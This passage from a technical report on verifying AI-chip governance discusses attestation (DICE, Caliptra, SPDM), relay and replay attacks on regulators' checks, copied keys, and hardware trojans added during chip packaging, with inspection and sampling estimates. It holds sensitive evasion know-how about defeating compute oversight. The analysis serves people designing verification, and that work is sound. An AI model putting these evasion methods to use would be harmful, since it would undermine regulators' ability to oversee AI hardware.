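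Memory is harder to protect in this way. A link needs only one running count in each direction, but a processor may reread any block of memory at any time, so memory needs a count for every block. If each 64-byte block had an 8-byte count and an 8-byte tag, a terabyte of memory would need another 250 gigabytes to store them, and the processor would have to do extra reading and writing. Intel's earlier version of SGX for PCs had stronger protection, which Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave up to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

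Encrypting the link would help a regulator less than it would help a cloud customer. The owner of a governed chip may legitimately control the software at the host end, and can send the GPU anything it will accept, even through a perfectly encrypted channel. Encryption also does not apply to a plain electrical signal, such as the one that holds a processor in reset.

### Proving where a server belongs

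A hardware fix for the memory attacks is still some way off. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the encryption in existing processors through an update. Almost a year later, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concluded that waiting for robust hardware fixes was "not realistic as of 2026". It instead proposes proving which organisation manages a server. The organisation signs a certificate containing the unique ID of each of its processors, and whoever checks an attestation report confirms that the ID in it matches a certificate. This adds about five milliseconds to a check. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD's VLEK keys tie reports to a particular cloud company.

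All of these prevent an outsider from passing off a server elsewhere as one in a guarded data centre. But Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's own machines, whereas the owner of a governed chip can. A regulator could adapt the idea by signing certificates itself, only for servers at sites its inspectors monitor. It would revoke a server's certificate when the server leaves the site. That would make it harder to use reports from an unapproved site, though it wouldn't stop tampering between inspections. Guards also wouldn't stop a software-only attack like Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan.

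### Pairing the chips or moving the root of trust

To bind an external security chip to a GPU, the factory could pair them by storing the security chip's public key permanently in the GPU. The GPU would then refuse to start without a signed answer to a fresh random number. This would defeat a missing or substitute security chip, but it would prove only that the right chip was somewhere on the line. It could be answering correctly while the GPU loaded firmware that it had never seen. A better version would tie the answer to the firmware:

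1. The GPU loads the firmware into its internal memory and computes the hash.
2. It sends the security chip a fresh random number.
3. The security chip signs that number, the hash of the firmware it approved and the minimum version it accepts.
4. The GPU checks the signature, the hash and the version before running anything.

An interposer could stop the GPU from starting by blocking this exchange, but it couldn't make the GPU run firmware that the security chip had rejected. To do that, an attacker would have to steal the security chip's private key or cause a fault that made the GPU skip the check. The drawback is that if the security chip failed, the owner would lose the GPU unless the maker authorised a replacement chip, much as Framework could offer only a new main board when a paired flash chip failed.

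The GPU's permanent boot code would have to enforce this exchange, so pairing probably requires new silicon. A chipmaker that is already changing the silicon might do better to put the root of trust and the minimum version on the die, because the owner can't reroute wires there. Hopper's boot ROM already checks signatures on the die. On-die checks would still be vulnerable to voltage faults and boot ROM bugs. The external chip could still manage updates and restore damaged firmware. Bypassing it would then remove the owner's backup but would not let them run an older release.

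## How components prove their identity to a remote checker

Moving the root of trust onto the die makes it harder to run the wrong firmware, but a regulator in another country can't see whether it worked. The regulator has to rely on attestation reports, and people often read three claims into such a report:

- A particular key signed it.
- A particular component holds that key.
- That component is doing the work the regulator cares about.

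A valid signature proves only that the report was signed with the key. It doesn't prove that a particular component holds the key or is doing the work. The first depends on how the maker installed the key and whether anyone has since copied it, and the second on the wiring, the owner's software and what happens after the report. In the TEE.fail experiment, a report from a genuine GPU passed Nvidia's attestation, but the GPU was in another computer.

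### Keys computed from the firmware

If all the firmware on a chip could use one permanent signing key, altered firmware could sign a report that described it as genuine. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) prevents this by computing the key from the firmware itself. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), the industry standard for DICE, sets out what happens when a chip resets:

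1. The engine hashes the first piece of firmware.
2. It combines the hash with the unique device secret, a number that differs on every chip.
3. It blocks access to the device secret until the next reset and erases any traces from memory.
4. It starts the firmware and hands over the combined result, which is also secret.

If U is the device secret, F₁ the firmware and H a hash function, one permitted way of combining them is

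c₁ = H(U ‖ H(F₁)),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Nobody can feasibly work back from c₁ to U.

Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a detailed recipe for chipmakers, repeats the calculation at every later stage, using the previous stage's secret in place of U. Leaving out some other inputs, the next two secrets are

c₂ = KDF(c₁, H(F₂)) and c₃ = KDF(c₂, H(F₃)),

where KDF is a key derivation function. Each stage turns its secret into a pair of signing keys and signs a certificate for the next stage's public key. The certificate also describes the next stage's code. An outside authority certifies the key derived from U during manufacturing, so a checker can follow the certificates from a report back to the factory.

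Suppose an owner gets past the signature check and changes one byte of F₂:

| Stage | Firmware | Hash of firmware | Secret and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | Same | Same |
| 2 | One byte changed | Different | Different |
| 3 | Unchanged | Same | Different |

The third stage gets new keys even though its code is the same, because c₃ depends on c₂. The altered firmware also can't recover the old c₂, because that would require c₁, which the first stage has to erase or lock before handing over control.

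The altered firmware still gets a working key, and the first stage signs a certificate for it, but the certificate contains the altered firmware's hash. So DICE doesn't stop the wrong firmware from running, and it protects a regulator only if somebody checks the hashes.

Google's profile also mixes the chip's security settings, a fingerprint of the key that authorised the firmware, and a mode such as normal, debug or recovery into the chip's key. Two chips with identical code but different settings therefore get different keys. This matters because a signed release can behave differently under different settings.

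The profile has a second, optional secret for encrypting stored data. This secret doesn't depend on the code hash, so that the data stays readable after an update. An old release authorised by the same maker could therefore read the data too. A governed chip would need keys tied to the firmware version for its licence records.

The DICE engine doesn't measure itself, so if the maker updates it, the keys normally stay the same and outsiders have to trust the update. A fault during the hashing, like the one the laser caused on the RP2350, could also give altered firmware a genuine key.

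The standard also allows the manufacturer or the owner to know the device secret, depending on how the factory sets it. An owner who knew it could sign reports for any firmware, so a governed chip would have to keep it from the owner. Google describes one method in which the factory generates the secret, programs it into the chip and destroys its own copy. In another, the chip combines its own random number with one from the factory, so no outsider ever has the whole secret. A regulator should prefer the second method, because it doesn't depend on the factory deleting anything.

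### An open design for the root of trust

Chipmakers usually keep the designs of their roots of trust confidential. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a root of trust that any chipmaker can build into its die, and its circuit design and firmware are public. It measures the chip's firmware at startup, derives DICE keys and signs reports. Version 2.0 added signatures meant to withstand quantum computers.

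A published design would be especially useful for an agreement between governments that distrust each other's chipmakers, since both could check it for mistakes. But a company's support for Caliptra doesn't show that a particular AI chip contains it. A regulator would need the maker to state which version each product uses and which attacks it is meant to resist.

The checker would also need evidence that the factory built the published design. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list as an open research problem how to check that a scan of a chip's layout matches the code that describes its design. They also call for well-vetted open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, and for the leading AI chips to adopt them. Caliptra supplies part of what they call for, but it doesn't make a chip's firmware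 enforce a licence.

### An SPDM exchange, message by message

A checker needs a standard way to ask for these reports. Most of the industry uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from a standards body called DMTF whose members include AMD, Intel, Huawei and Nvidia. Cremers, Dax and Naska, in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, reconstructed the protocol from almost 200 pages of specification. When a device has a certificate, a full check goes like this:

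1. The checker asks which versions of SPDM the device supports and picks the highest they share.
2. They exchange lists of capabilities, such as whether the device has certificates.
3. They agree on cryptographic algorithms. The standard doesn't say how to choose among them.
4. The checker asks for a hash of the device's certificate. If it doesn't already have a matching copy, it fetches the whole certificate and follows it back to an authority it trusts.
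5. The checker sends a challenge, a fresh random number. The device signs it together with a record of the conversation so far, which proves that it can use the private key now.
6. The checker sends another random number and asks for measurements. The device returns them with a signature.

SPDM doesn't define what a measurement contains, so it might be a hash of the firmware, a version number or something else the maker chooses. Signing the measurements is optional too. A regulator would have to require signatures, because anyone on the network could forge an unsigned report. The specification recommends completing step 5 before step 6, but Cremers and colleagues found that signed measurements were just as trustworthy without step 5.

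The two sides can then agree on session keys and encrypt everything they send, as Nvidia's driver and GPU do.

The exchange is quick. In *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023) ran SPDM on simple virtual devices and found that setup took tens of milliseconds. But encrypting the data afterwards slowed long sequential reads and writes on a virtual hard drive by several orders of magnitude. A real GPU would give different figures, but the time needed to get a report probably wouldn't stop a regulator from asking often.

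### Comparing measurements with reference values

The hash in a report is useful only when the checker compares it with a reference value, the hash that the approved firmware should produce. The maker usually publishes these values in a signed file called a reference integrity manifest. The US National Security Agency's *TCG Component RIM* describes a version of this file for individual parts such as graphics adapters, with extensions for SPDM reports.

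Nvidia releases a manifest of expected measurements with each new driver and each new version of the GPU's start-up firmware. Hashing every register and all the memory in a GPU would be impractical, so the GPU measures only selected states that matter to security. If the measurements match the manifest, those states are as Nvidia expects. A match would not show whether the GPU complied with a licence rule that depended on a setting outside the selection.

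A regulator also can't accept every release in the maker's manifests, because the release from before the licence rule has a genuine reference value there too. The regulator needs its own, shorter list of acceptable releases, and it has to remove a release when the maker finds a serious flaw in it. It also needs some reason to believe that an approved release enforces the rule. If the maker lets them, inspectors could read the source code, build the firmware themselves and confirm that its hash matches the approved release's.

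### Identities inside a GB200 system

Nvidia's GB200 systems show how unevenly identities are spread across real hardware. A large GB200 system has its GPUs in compute trays, which connect through separate switch trays. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* lists everything in a switch tray that can attest:

| What the report covers | Where the signing key is |
|---|---|
| Management controller's firmware | External root of trust |
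| Configuration of a programmable chip | External root of trust |
| Switch chip's firmware | External root of trust |
| Start-up firmware of the tray's processor | External root of trust |
| Operating system's bootloaders and some start-up settings | Trusted platform module (TPM) |

The switch chip, like the management controller, doesn't sign its own reports here. A separate security chip signs for the firmware in the switch chip's flash memory, so the report is evidence about the switch chip only if the wiring between them is intact. Reports from a Hopper GPU are better evidence about the GPU itself because its identity key is on the die. Anything missing from the list, such as a voltage regulator, can't identify itself.

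The reports cover both copies of each component's firmware, which would help a regulator find an outdated spare copy that was preventing an anti-rollback counter from advancing.

The tray's management controller, which belongs to the owner, collects the SPDM reports and passes them on. It can't forge them without the keys, but it may be able to pass off an old report as new. One of Nvidia's interfaces lets the checker omit the random number, in which case the controller generates one. The owner could then offer a report collected last month, before a change of firmware. To rule this out, a regulator would always have to supply its own number and look for it in the signed reply.

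Only Nvidia can certify these identities. Nvidia says its external roots of trust don't support certificates from anyone else, although SPDM allows a device to store up to eight certificates, which might have left room for a regulator's own. The regulator therefore has to trust Nvidia's certificate authority and the factory records behind it. The same restriction prevents the owner from installing a rival certificate.

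### What the formal analyses proved

Nobody had published a serious security analysis of SPDM before Cremers and colleagues studied version 1.2.1. DMTF's own public material on threats was three pages long. The researchers used Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs or attacks in a mathematical model of a protocol. The attacker in their models can read, change, block or invent any message on the network, but can't break the cryptography. Building the models took about six or seven person-months.

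The most important result for attestation assumes that an honest device generated the public key used in the check. If the check succeeds, the device that owns the key took part in the exchange and the measurements arrived unchanged. Similar results have been proved for encrypted sessions. None of these results apply to a key that a thief generated and then persuaded the certificate authority to certify.

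They also found several weaknesses in the design and suggested repairs:

- Some sessions use a secret key that both sides already share. In that mode, the device may leave out its own random number, so protection against replay depends on a session number to which each side contributes only two bytes. If the device picked its half at random, an attacker who kept replaying an old opening message would need about 65,536 attempts on average to get a match. The repair is to require the device's random number.
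- SPDM allows counters in place of some random numbers, but a reset may erase a counter. The protocol should depend less on them.
- A manufacturer can add messages of its own that reuse the protocol's secrets, which could undo the proofs. The standard should forbid that.
- Someone may be able to install certificates on a device remotely. Devices should refuse by default.
- SPDM authenticates keys, not devices. The signed record of the conversation should include a hardware identifier.

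That last repair would stop some mix-ups, but it wouldn't help against theft, since someone with a stolen key could include the stolen identifier too.

The protocol was too complex for Tamarin to handle as a single model, so the researchers split it into four. Separate models can't reveal an attack that begins in one mode and finishes in another. A flaw of that kind became public in May 2023 in libspdm, DMTF's sample implementation. An attacker could open a session under the public-key rules and close it with a message from the shared-key mode, skipping the step where the device checks who is at the other end. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023) classifies the flaw as improper authentication and links to two patches. The same three researchers later modelled the modes together, found attacks that cross between them, and proved that a repaired version authenticates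 correctly.

For a governed chip, a flaw like this would be most dangerous if the device accepted commands over the session, such as to install a new licence or change its settings. It matters less for reports, where the regulator does the checking. The proofs don't automatically cover the GB200 switch tray, because it uses SPDM 1.1.

### Relay attacks

In a relay attack, the owner passes the regulator's challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and returns that device's answer. Suppose a regulator wants to check the GPU in server A, which is running altered firmware. The owner's software forwards the challenge to an untouched GPU in server B and returns its answer unchanged. The answer contains the right random number and has a valid signature over approved measurements.

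*PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposed protocol for attesting software, has a different remedy for each of four attacks. Freshness protects against replay, integrity against tampering, and authenticity against forgery. A relayed report is fresh, intact and authentic, so the remedy for relaying is to bind the host's identity to the code it runs.

A regulator can specify the exact identity it expects in server A, so that B's answer doesn't match. But it then has to know which identity belongs in which server, and a protocol alone can't match identities to physical chips.

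A cloud customer can defend itself better by sending its data through an encrypted session that ends inside the GPU that attested. The owner can relay the encrypted traffic, but only that GPU can decrypt it, so that GPU has to do the work. A regulator usually sends queries but no work, so the owner can have a compliant GPU respond while another GPU does the training. An encrypted session with the compliant GPU wouldn't reveal this.

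Measuring the delay helps detect a relay only over long distances. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each extra millisecond in the round trip could mean the device is up to 100 kilometres further away. If the time a device takes to sign varies by several milliseconds, the regulator might detect a relay to another continent, but not one to the next room.

### Copied keys

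How much damage a stolen secret does depends on where it sits in the chain:

| What leaks | What a thief can sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One firmware stage's secret | Reports that this chip is running that firmware | Update the firmware and stop accepting the old release |
| The device secret | Reports that this chip is running any firmware | Revoke the chip's identity |
| The maker's certificate key | Reports from any number of invented chips | Replace the authority and recertify genuine chips |

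If an attacker steals the secret that DICE derives from a chip's firmware, the leak is fairly easy to repair, because a firmware update gives the chip a new secret that the attacker can't compute. Losing the device secret is much worse, since it normally stays the same for the chip's whole life.

If an owner copies one chip's key to a thousand devices, a regulator that keeps a list of identities would notice, as it would with a stolen Intel key. But it couldn't tell from the reports which device is genuine, so it would have to revoke the identity and send an inspector.

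### Silent parts and moved parts

A part that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off, too old to support SPDM, or deliberately hidden. An implant's designer would have no reason to make it respond. The regulator therefore needs a list of the parts that should respond, and can't get it from the owner's management controller, which could leave some out. The maker could supply a signed list for each server before shipping it.

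The regulator then has to decide how many unresponsive chips to tolerate. If 1% of the GPUs in a ten-thousand-GPU data centre are out of service at any time, a hundred can be unresponsive without any violation. An owner could therefore hide a hundred working GPUs by claiming they were out of service. The regulator could treat every unresponsive chip as a violation until it responds or an inspector sees it, but then honest owners would be treated as violators whenever a network cable failed.

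A genuine part on the wrong board is harder to detect because its responses are correct. If someone moves an external root of trust to another board, its key and certificate go with it. On a GB200 switch tray, the management controller's records link each root of trust to the component it protects, but the link comes from the owner's controller and isn't part of the signed measurements. A GPU with its key on the die keeps its identity when someone moves it, so the report still describes the right GPU, though not where it is.

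Regulators could record which component identities usually appear together and investigate when the set changes. Routine repairs would change it too, so owners would have to report them. Pairing the parts at the factory would be stronger but would make repairs harder.

### Keeping approved firmware in place between checks

DICE measures each boot stage as it starts, so a report describes what the chip loaded at its last start-up. An owner could pass a regulator's check, restart the chip with altered firmware, and restore the approved release before the next check.

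Surprise checks with a short deadline make it much harder for an owner to restore the approved firmware before answering. On a Hopper GPU, the hardware is supposed to prevent changes to loaded firmware until the next reset, so the owner would have to restart the chip first. If a restart took a minute and the answer were due in five seconds, the owner would miss the deadline.

The checks needn't be frequent to catch a large violation. Suppose each chip gets a challenge at unpredictable times, once every T hours on average, and the owner runs altered firmware on N chips for t hours. If the checks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

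e^(−Nt/T).

If each chip is checked about once a day, ten chips running altered firmware for an hour would escape detection about 66% of the time. A thousand chips would face about 42 checks in that hour and have practically no chance of escaping. Such checks therefore suit rules about large training runs, which need thousands of chips. These estimates assume that the owner hasn't extracted the chips' keys and that missing a deadline to respond has consequences. Without consequences, the owner could blame the network and answer later.

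A regulator could instead keep an encrypted session open with each chip. The session keys exist only in working memory, so a restart would destroy them and the regulator would notice the break. Nvidia's H100 already has something similar in its confidential computing mode, where the GPU must reset and wipe its memory before replacing a lost session with the driver. An unbroken session would be good evidence that the chip hadn't restarted, but an attacker could exploit a bug in the running firmware without a restart, and the measurements from start-up would still look correct.

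For that reason it would be unwise to rely on firmware reports alone. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence for international agreements, covering the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Some of them could help to fill the gaps between reports:

- Security features on the chip could log traces of its activity for confidential analysis. The logs would cover the whole period, but they are only as trustworthy as the chip that keeps them.
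- Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the work the owner has declared.
- Sensors could measure things like power use, which inspectors would compare with what the declared work should need.

The taps and sensors are separate from the chip, so they could expose undeclared work even if the chip's reports were false. Inspectors could fit some versions to existing chips. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

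None of this is ready to use against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. They list even the basic task of checking a chip's workload from trusted system software as unsolved. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their success depends on how many employees know about the cheating and how loyal those employees are to the state.

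## Hardware trojans added during packaging and assembly

An attestation report covers only what a chip measures about itself. If a packaging plant hid another circuit beside the main die, the die could run approved firmware and sign an accurate report while the hidden circuit interfered with signals the die depends on.

Such a circuit would be a hardware trojan, a deliberate, hidden change to a circuit that makes it misbehave. Engineers describe a trojan by its trigger and its effect. The trigger is the condition that activates it, such as a date or a particular number on a set of wires. Some trojans have no trigger and are always active. The effect is what goes wrong, such as a leaked key or a chip that stops working. On a governed chip, the trigger might be a particular number in a licence file, and the effect might be a usage meter that stops counting.

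People sometimes use the word for other problems that need different remedies:

| | Deliberate? | Hidden from the buyer? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware trojan | Yes | Yes | A circuit that freezes the usage meter on a secret signal |
| Design bug | No | Usually, and from the maker too | The flaw in the Tegra X1's boot ROM |
| Documented remote control | Yes | No | The halt in Petrie's offline licensing |
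| Counterfeit part | The false description is deliberate | Yes | A used GPU sold as new |

A bug and a trojan can be physically identical and differ only in the designer's intention. One part can also belong in two rows. For example, the fake Trezor wallet was a counterfeit, and its replacement chip ran malicious firmware.

### What a packaging plant can do that a foundry can't

A foundry makes dies from the chip company's design file, so an attacker at the foundry has to change the die. This is possible even when designers try to prevent it. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to harden layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

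A packaging plant receives finished dies and, for a large AI chip, places the GPU die and several stacks of memory on a silicon interposer. An attacker at the plant could add an unauthorized die, or substitute an altered interposer or memory stack, without changing the GPU die.

Nvidia leaves the H100's memory unencrypted because it considers opening the package impractical. That reason doesn't apply to a packaging plant, which handles the parts before closing the package.

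The argument that packaging is the weak point in a governed chip's supply chain has five premises:

1. Somebody who wants to defeat the rule can get at the parts before they are sealed together.
2. That person knows enough about the design to interfere usefully.
3. The package has room for the addition, and a way to connect it.
4. The addition survives testing and inspection.
5. It does something worth the trouble, such as making a meter read too low.

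### Access and collusion

Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a discussion of how to build trustworthy secure chips, says that steps such as packaging and testing may give as many as 10 parties access to an unfinished chip. The number of separate companies can be smaller. For example, TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes the H100's GPU die, also does much of the packaging. A company that could already alter the die gains less from also having access during packaging.

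A packaging worker acting alone has little reason to free someone else's chips from a licence. Collusion is more likely, with the eventual owner paying or pressuring someone at the plant. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) rate such partnerships from 0 to 10 in a NIST white paper, *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. For trojans, a conspiracy of the designer, the integrator (who combines design blocks from different sources) and the manufacturer scores 10. The designer and integrator alone score 8, and the integrator and manufacturer alone score 6.

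These scores are judgements, and they only rank the groups by how dangerous they are. The designer is the most dangerous because someone who knows the inside of a chip can pick a trigger that testers would almost never activate. A manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, which is easier to spot.

The white paper's claim that trojans can be inserted only before packaging is also a direct objection to the packaging argument. But its example concerns circuits inside the die, and it counts packaging as part of manufacturing, one of the stages it describes as dangerous. Rekhi and colleagues plan to extend their work to 3D heterogeneous integration, the stacking and joining of different dies in one package, so the present scale of their work doesn't rule out a foreign die.

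It also leaves the chip's user out of the trojan analysis, since a user can't insert a trojan. This omission matters for a governed chip because the owner can tell the plant what the trojan should do, supply the trigger years later and reward everyone involved.

### Knowledge of the design

A packaging plant doesn't receive the full circuit design, but it needs a map of the connections between dies to join them. That map may be most of what an attacker at the plant needs to attack the signals between dies. Published designs such as Caliptra help attackers as well as inspectors.

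Outsiders can learn a lot about a secret design. In *Interdiction in Practice*, Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues (2019) studied the Kingston DataTraveler 5000, an encrypted USB drive that the US government had certified under its FIPS 140-2 security standard. The drive encrypts files with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that loads its circuit layout from a configuration file each time it powers on. The drive stored that file in ordinary flash memory, in a secret format.

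The researchers worked out enough of the format to find the encryption circuit. They softened the protective epoxy with heat, which was much easier than they expected, and replaced the configuration with their own. The altered circuit still scrambled the data, but the calculation was now linear, so an attacker with 32 known pieces of data and their encrypted versions could solve it like a set of simultaneous equations. Anyone who later stole the drive could read everything on it.

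This trojan had no trigger. The owner would probably never have noticed it, because the same faulty circuit encrypted and decrypted the files, so documents saved and opened normally. Comparing the encrypted data with the output of a correct implementation would have exposed the change immediately. Tampering with a meter that both counts and reports usage would likewise go unnoticed until someone compared its reading with an independent measurement, such as one from the power sensors that Baker and colleagues propose.

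The experiment imitates someone intercepting a parcel, not an attack at a packaging plant. Swierczynski and colleagues concede that people may dispute whether a changed configuration file is a "true" hardware trojan. They count it as one because it changes the circuit that the chip implements. They estimate that each attack takes about one day once the preparation is complete, but this estimate applies to programmable chips. A GPU's circuits are permanent, so an attacker can't rewrite them from flash.

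### Room in the package, and what it costs

Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer who has spent years tracing fakes in his own supply chains, estimates in *Supply Chain Security Talk* that these attacks take anywhere from a penny and a few seconds to hundreds of thousands of dollars and months of work. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) reproduces his estimates for implants inside a package. He puts the cost in the low tens of thousands of dollars if thin wires connect the chip to its package, and in the middle hundreds of thousands if the package is barely larger than the die. Margin Research adds that the trade in fake chips lowers these costs, because forgers develop the same skills.

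Neither kind of package resembles an H100's. An H100's package probably has room for an extra die, since the GPU die alone covers about 814 square millimetres and a simple controller can fit in one or two. The difficulty is wiring, because the added die needs power and a connection to the signals it is meant to change, and the interposer has wires only for the parts its designers planned. The attacker would probably need a redesigned interposer, so Huang's figures are a poor guide to the total.

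That design work is a one-time cost. The cost per chip could be very low because the plant's machines would install the addition along with everything else. For anyone who wants ten thousand ungoverned chips, this makes adding parts during packaging much more attractive than soldering them onto finished boards.

### Comparing a die with its design file

The most thorough way to look for trojans is to photograph the circuits and compare them with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in 2023 on four chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team ground and etched the chips, took thousands of electron microscope images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare each standard cell (a small ready-made circuit that performs one logical operation) with the design file.

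Researchers in one study couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so they altered the design files and tested whether software could detect that the chips no longer matched. The software found 37 of 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip.

The method did poorly on the hardest cases, which is not apparent from its overall score. These were 24 changes, six on each chip, in which the team swapped one working cell for another. The software missed three of the six on the 28-nanometre chip. A bigger chip would also produce more false alarms. One per 3,000 cells is manageable in this experiment, but the same rate on a chip with a billion cells would leave people about 330,000 to check.

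In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the images Puschner's team had used. They found that some cells with different functions look the same however good the picture is, although Puschner's team had thought sharper images might solve the problem. Dorschel's team compared the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers, and scored each pair of cells by the share of vias that match. If 12 of the 16 vias in two cells line up, the score is 0.75.

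On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells with different functions had the maximum similarity score of 1. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips each had one such pair. The 65-nanometre chip had none, though its most similar pair scored 0.97. Most of the lookalike pairs are logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it.

Dorschel and colleagues needed only two such swaps to insert a serious trojan into a 28-nanometre design for a small open-source processor. With two cells replaced by their opposites, the processor treated every program as fully privileged, so any program could read secret keys or bypass the checks on firmware. The 65-nanometre version needed three swaps. The researchers tested both only in simulation. In a manufactured chip, the trojan would be discovered once somebody noticed an ordinary program doing something forbidden, and hiding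 it behind a trigger would take many more changes.

The remedy has little effect on the circuit if the chipmaker applies it before manufacture. Dorschel and colleagues set the design software to avoid the nine cell types in the identical pairs, which made the circuit 0.013% larger and increased its power use by 0.022%. An attacker can still insert one of the banned cells, but it will no longer look like a cell that belongs in the circuit. The researchers expect the problem to grow as features shrink. They are extrapolating from a single 28-nanometre library, but the prospect is worrying for AI chips, whose features are several generations smaller.

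Both studies assume that the design file contains no trojans. The software reports differences between the chip and the file, so it can detect a trojan added by the foundry but not one that the designer put in the file. A regulator that wanted to use this method would first have to get the file from the chipmaker and find reasons to trust it.

Comparing only the main die with its design file would miss a trojan added at packaging, because the die would match. Inspectors would also have to examine the interposer, the memory and the package, and would need a trusted design file for each.

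### What each kind of inspection can see

Other methods cover some of that ground:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X-ray | Outlines of dies, bond wires and solder joints | Transistors, and an altered part of the right size |
| Electron microscope | Individual cells | Lookalike cells, and every chip except the sample it destroys |
| High-energy X-ray imaging | Wiring and transistors in three dimensions | Very little that is geometric, but few places can do it |
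| Infrared camera | Blocks of circuitry, seen through the back of the die | Single gates, and whatever lies beneath the die's metal layers |
| Electrical tests | Wrong answers to the questions asked, and large changes in power use | Small or dormant circuits |
| Thermal camera | Heat from an added circuit that is working | A dormant circuit, or a faint one beside a hot GPU |

Ordinary X-rays are best suited to finding an extra die, because they show the size of each die and don't destroy the package. But they reveal little about the circuits on a die, because silicon is nearly transparent to them (Huang, 2023, *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*). An attacker who expected an X-ray would replace an existing part with one of the same size.

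High-energy X-rays can show the circuits themselves, but they need a light source the size of a building. *Nothing can hide from ptychographic X ray laminography* (IEEE Spectrum, 2022) describes how a team began examining an Intel processor by cutting out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide, because its small size greatly simplified the task.

Huang's own method uses a modified digital camera and infrared light, which passes through silicon. It works on a chip soldered to its board if the back of the die is exposed. His sharpest image has a resolution of 1.13 micrometres per pixel, enough to see blocks of memory but not single logic gates. LWN's *Huang*, a later update on the project, reports that the method can readily check whether a chip has the right amount of memory and number of processor cores. The light reflects off the metal just above the transistors, so an image of an AI package would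 show the GPU die but not the interposer underneath.

Huang suggests combining the camera with self-tests. A trojan needs extra circuitry to fake the right answers, and a demanding enough test makes that circuitry large enough to see. This would work better for a root of trust on its own small chip than for a GPU with layers of silicon beneath it.

Electrical testing is poor at finding trojans with rare triggers. If a trojan is triggered by one particular 64-bit number, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Measuring power use can reveal a trojan without triggering it, but only if the trojan is large enough. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), such measurements typically detect only trojans that are no more than three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design.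 For an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, that means a minimum of between 8 million and 80 million transistors. One of Petrie's security blocks needs only 40,000, so a trojan of similar complexity could be 200 times too small to find. Detection may have improved since 2015, but it would need to have improved by about that factor to find such a trojan.

Thermal imaging has a similar problem. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and an added circuit drawing 70 milliwatts would contribute one ten-thousandth of the heat. Switching the GPU off would remove most of the background heat but might also cut power to the trojan.

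### Inspecting a sample

Since the most revealing methods destroy the chip, inspectors can apply them only to a sample. This is less of a handicap than it seems. If a fraction f of the chips contain the trojan and each examination of an altered chip finds it with probability d, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − fd)^n.

Suppose an owner wants 1,000 ungoverned chips in a delivery of 10,000. If inspectors never missed a trojan in a chip they examined, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one by examining 29 randomly chosen chips. At $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost $870,000. If they detected the trojan in only half of the altered chips they examined, they would need a sample of 59 for the same chance. An owner who wants only ten altered chips would probably go undetected, but ten chips are of little use for training a large model.

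The inspectors have to choose the sample themselves, after delivery, because a plant that knew which chips they would take could supply clean ones. Huang calls the whole supply chain a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because hardware can change hands many times between inspection and use. A user can hash software just before running it, but the equivalent check for a chip would be to take it apart and examine every transistor and wire.

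The calculation also depends on d being well above zero. It probably is when inspectors are looking for a foreign die in a package whose correct layout they know. But d may be close to zero for a pair of lookalike cells, in which case a larger sample wouldn't help.

### Whether a trojan beside the die could falsify a meter

The last premise is the least certain. In Petrie's licensing design, the usage meter runs on the GPU die, so a circuit elsewhere in the package can't change the meter's count directly and can only change what the die receives.

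How useful such a trojan is depends on the design of the licensing system. If the licensing firmware kept its working data in the package's unencrypted memory, an altered interposer or memory stack could change its count. If a separate memory chip held the record of used licences, a trojan could replay an old version of the record, as bus interposers did on laptops. If the meter counted an external clock signal, a trojan could slow that signal, but this would also slow any computing that depended on the same clock.

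An added circuit might also cause voltage dips like those in the attack on AMD's processors. That attack used a microcontroller fitted to the board, but a packaging plant could build the equivalent into every chip, a few millimetres from the die. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this on an AI chip, and the circuit would still have to defeat any voltage detectors on the die.

A chipmaker can weaken the premise considerably by keeping the meter and its records on the main die, encrypting and authenticating data that leaves the die, and checking the clock and voltage internally. A trojan added during packaging could then stop or slow the chip, but would have trouble making it run without a licence. The premise is much stronger for a design that spreads its trusted parts across the package.

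Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification that relies on features inside AI chips, and warn that insecure chips may need replacing. Packaging chips at an accredited plant would reduce the risk, at least for a government that trusts the accreditor.

### China's suspicions about the H20

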